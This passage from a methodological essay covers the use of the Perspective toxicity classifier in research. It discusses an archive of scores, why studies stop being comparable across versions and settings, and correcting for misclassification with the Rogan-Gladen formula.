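Nobody will be able to follow this advice for Perspective scores after Jigsaw closes the service. Hartmann and colleagues' archive is a partial substitute. They sent Perspective 6,162,826 records from 77 datasets and benchmarks between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and received scores for 5,897,618 (95.7%). Most failures were in languages it does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each scored record includes scores for six attributes, the detected language and the time of the query.

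A team that has to switch classifiers can run the new one on texts from the archive that are similar to its own and compare the results with Perspective's. A study of tweets could use the HateDay dataset, which is meant to represent a single day on Twitter and has about 500,000 records in the archive. If the new classifier flagged twice as many texts, for example, the team would know not to mistake the effect of the switch for a real increase.

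The archive has several limits:

- It contains record identifiers and scores but no texts. Users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may have disappeared from the platforms.
- The scores all date from the summer of 2026. They can't confirm what Perspective returned for a study in 2019.
- The datasets are a collection of what was public, and nearly a third of the records come from Civil Comments. The overall share of toxic texts in the archive therefore says nothing about the internet.

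For older versions, researchers can use Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*, which contains the data from Pozzobon and colleagues' study, including published and rescored results. It covers only the few benchmarks and methods in that study.

### Does a shared measure keep studies comparable?

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) chose Perspective over newer detectors that might have been more accurate, because other researchers had studied it thoroughly and its limitations were well known. They admitted that they had no precise definition of toxicity, partly because they needed one measure that would work across very different tasks.

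This defence is reasonable because, if every team wrote its own definition of harm, readers could not tell whether a difference between two forums came from the forums or from the codebooks. Researchers can also allow for a known flaw, such as the inflated German scores, while a new classifier may have flaws nobody has found. Hartmann and colleagues, among Perspective's sharpest critics, agree that its wide use made studies easier to compare.

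Studies that use the same classifier are comparable only if they use the same version and settings. Pozzobon and colleagues found that HELM's toxicity results were not comparable with those of studies that followed Gehman and colleagues' procedure, although all of them used Perspective and the same prompts. HELM generated five continuations per prompt instead of 25, so each model had fewer chances to produce a toxic one. It also used Perspective's score for the first section of a text instead of the whole text. Finally, it counted identical continuations only once but still divided by five, so a model that produced the same toxic continuation five times got a toxic share of 20% instead of 100%.

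Comparisons between languages are unsafe even with identical settings, as Nogara and colleagues' German results show. Even when everything matches, studies are comparable only on the construct the tool measures. For example, two teams can correctly agree that toxicity scores fell on their forums even though hate speech rose on both.

Comparability is a good reason to report a common score alongside the study's own measure, with the settings others need to reproduce it, but it does not justify presenting that score as a measure of hate speech. The case for a shared measure is strongest when a benchmark scores all its models on the same day with the same settings, because most problems with comparability then affect only comparisons with other papers.

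### Does disclosure correct anything?

Adding a sentence about limitations doesn't change any of the numbers in a paper. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* describes Perspective and then warns that such tools have limitations and potential biases. Readers can't tell from this warning whether the scores are too high or too low, or for whom.

*Debiasing should be Good and Bad* (Morabito, Kabbara and Emami, 2023) describes its Perspective scores as a snapshot of one version of the tool. It also explains that Perspective registers negative language but not positive language, so a method that makes neutral text friendlier may show no improvement. This tells readers in which direction the scores could mislead, but not by how much. The paper recommends testing with several tools in future work. Postponing the remedy is common. Only one of the 48 text classification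 studies reviewed by TeBlunthuis and colleagues corrected for misclassification.

Disclosure is much more useful if it lets other people do the correction. Suppose the newspaper team labels a larger sample and reports that Perspective's sensitivity for hate speech was 50% in both periods, while its false positive rate was 3% before the change and 5% after it. A reader can put these figures into the Rogan-Gladen formula:

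before: (0.04 − 0.03) / (0.50 − 0.03) = 2.1%

after: (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 2.2%.

Almost the whole rise in flagged comments came from false alarms. A general warning about bias would never have revealed this.

Publishing the texts that a classifier scored can let other researchers correct a study's results. Liang and colleagues released all the outputs of HELM's models, partly so that others could examine how the conclusions depended on the toxicity detector. Pozzobon and colleagues could correct the ranking within months because they had those outputs. Researchers who can't share posts for legal or privacy reasons can at least publish identifiers, scores and error counts. But few readers will redo a study's calculations, so a team that knows its error rates should correct its own results and put the corrected figure in the abstract.
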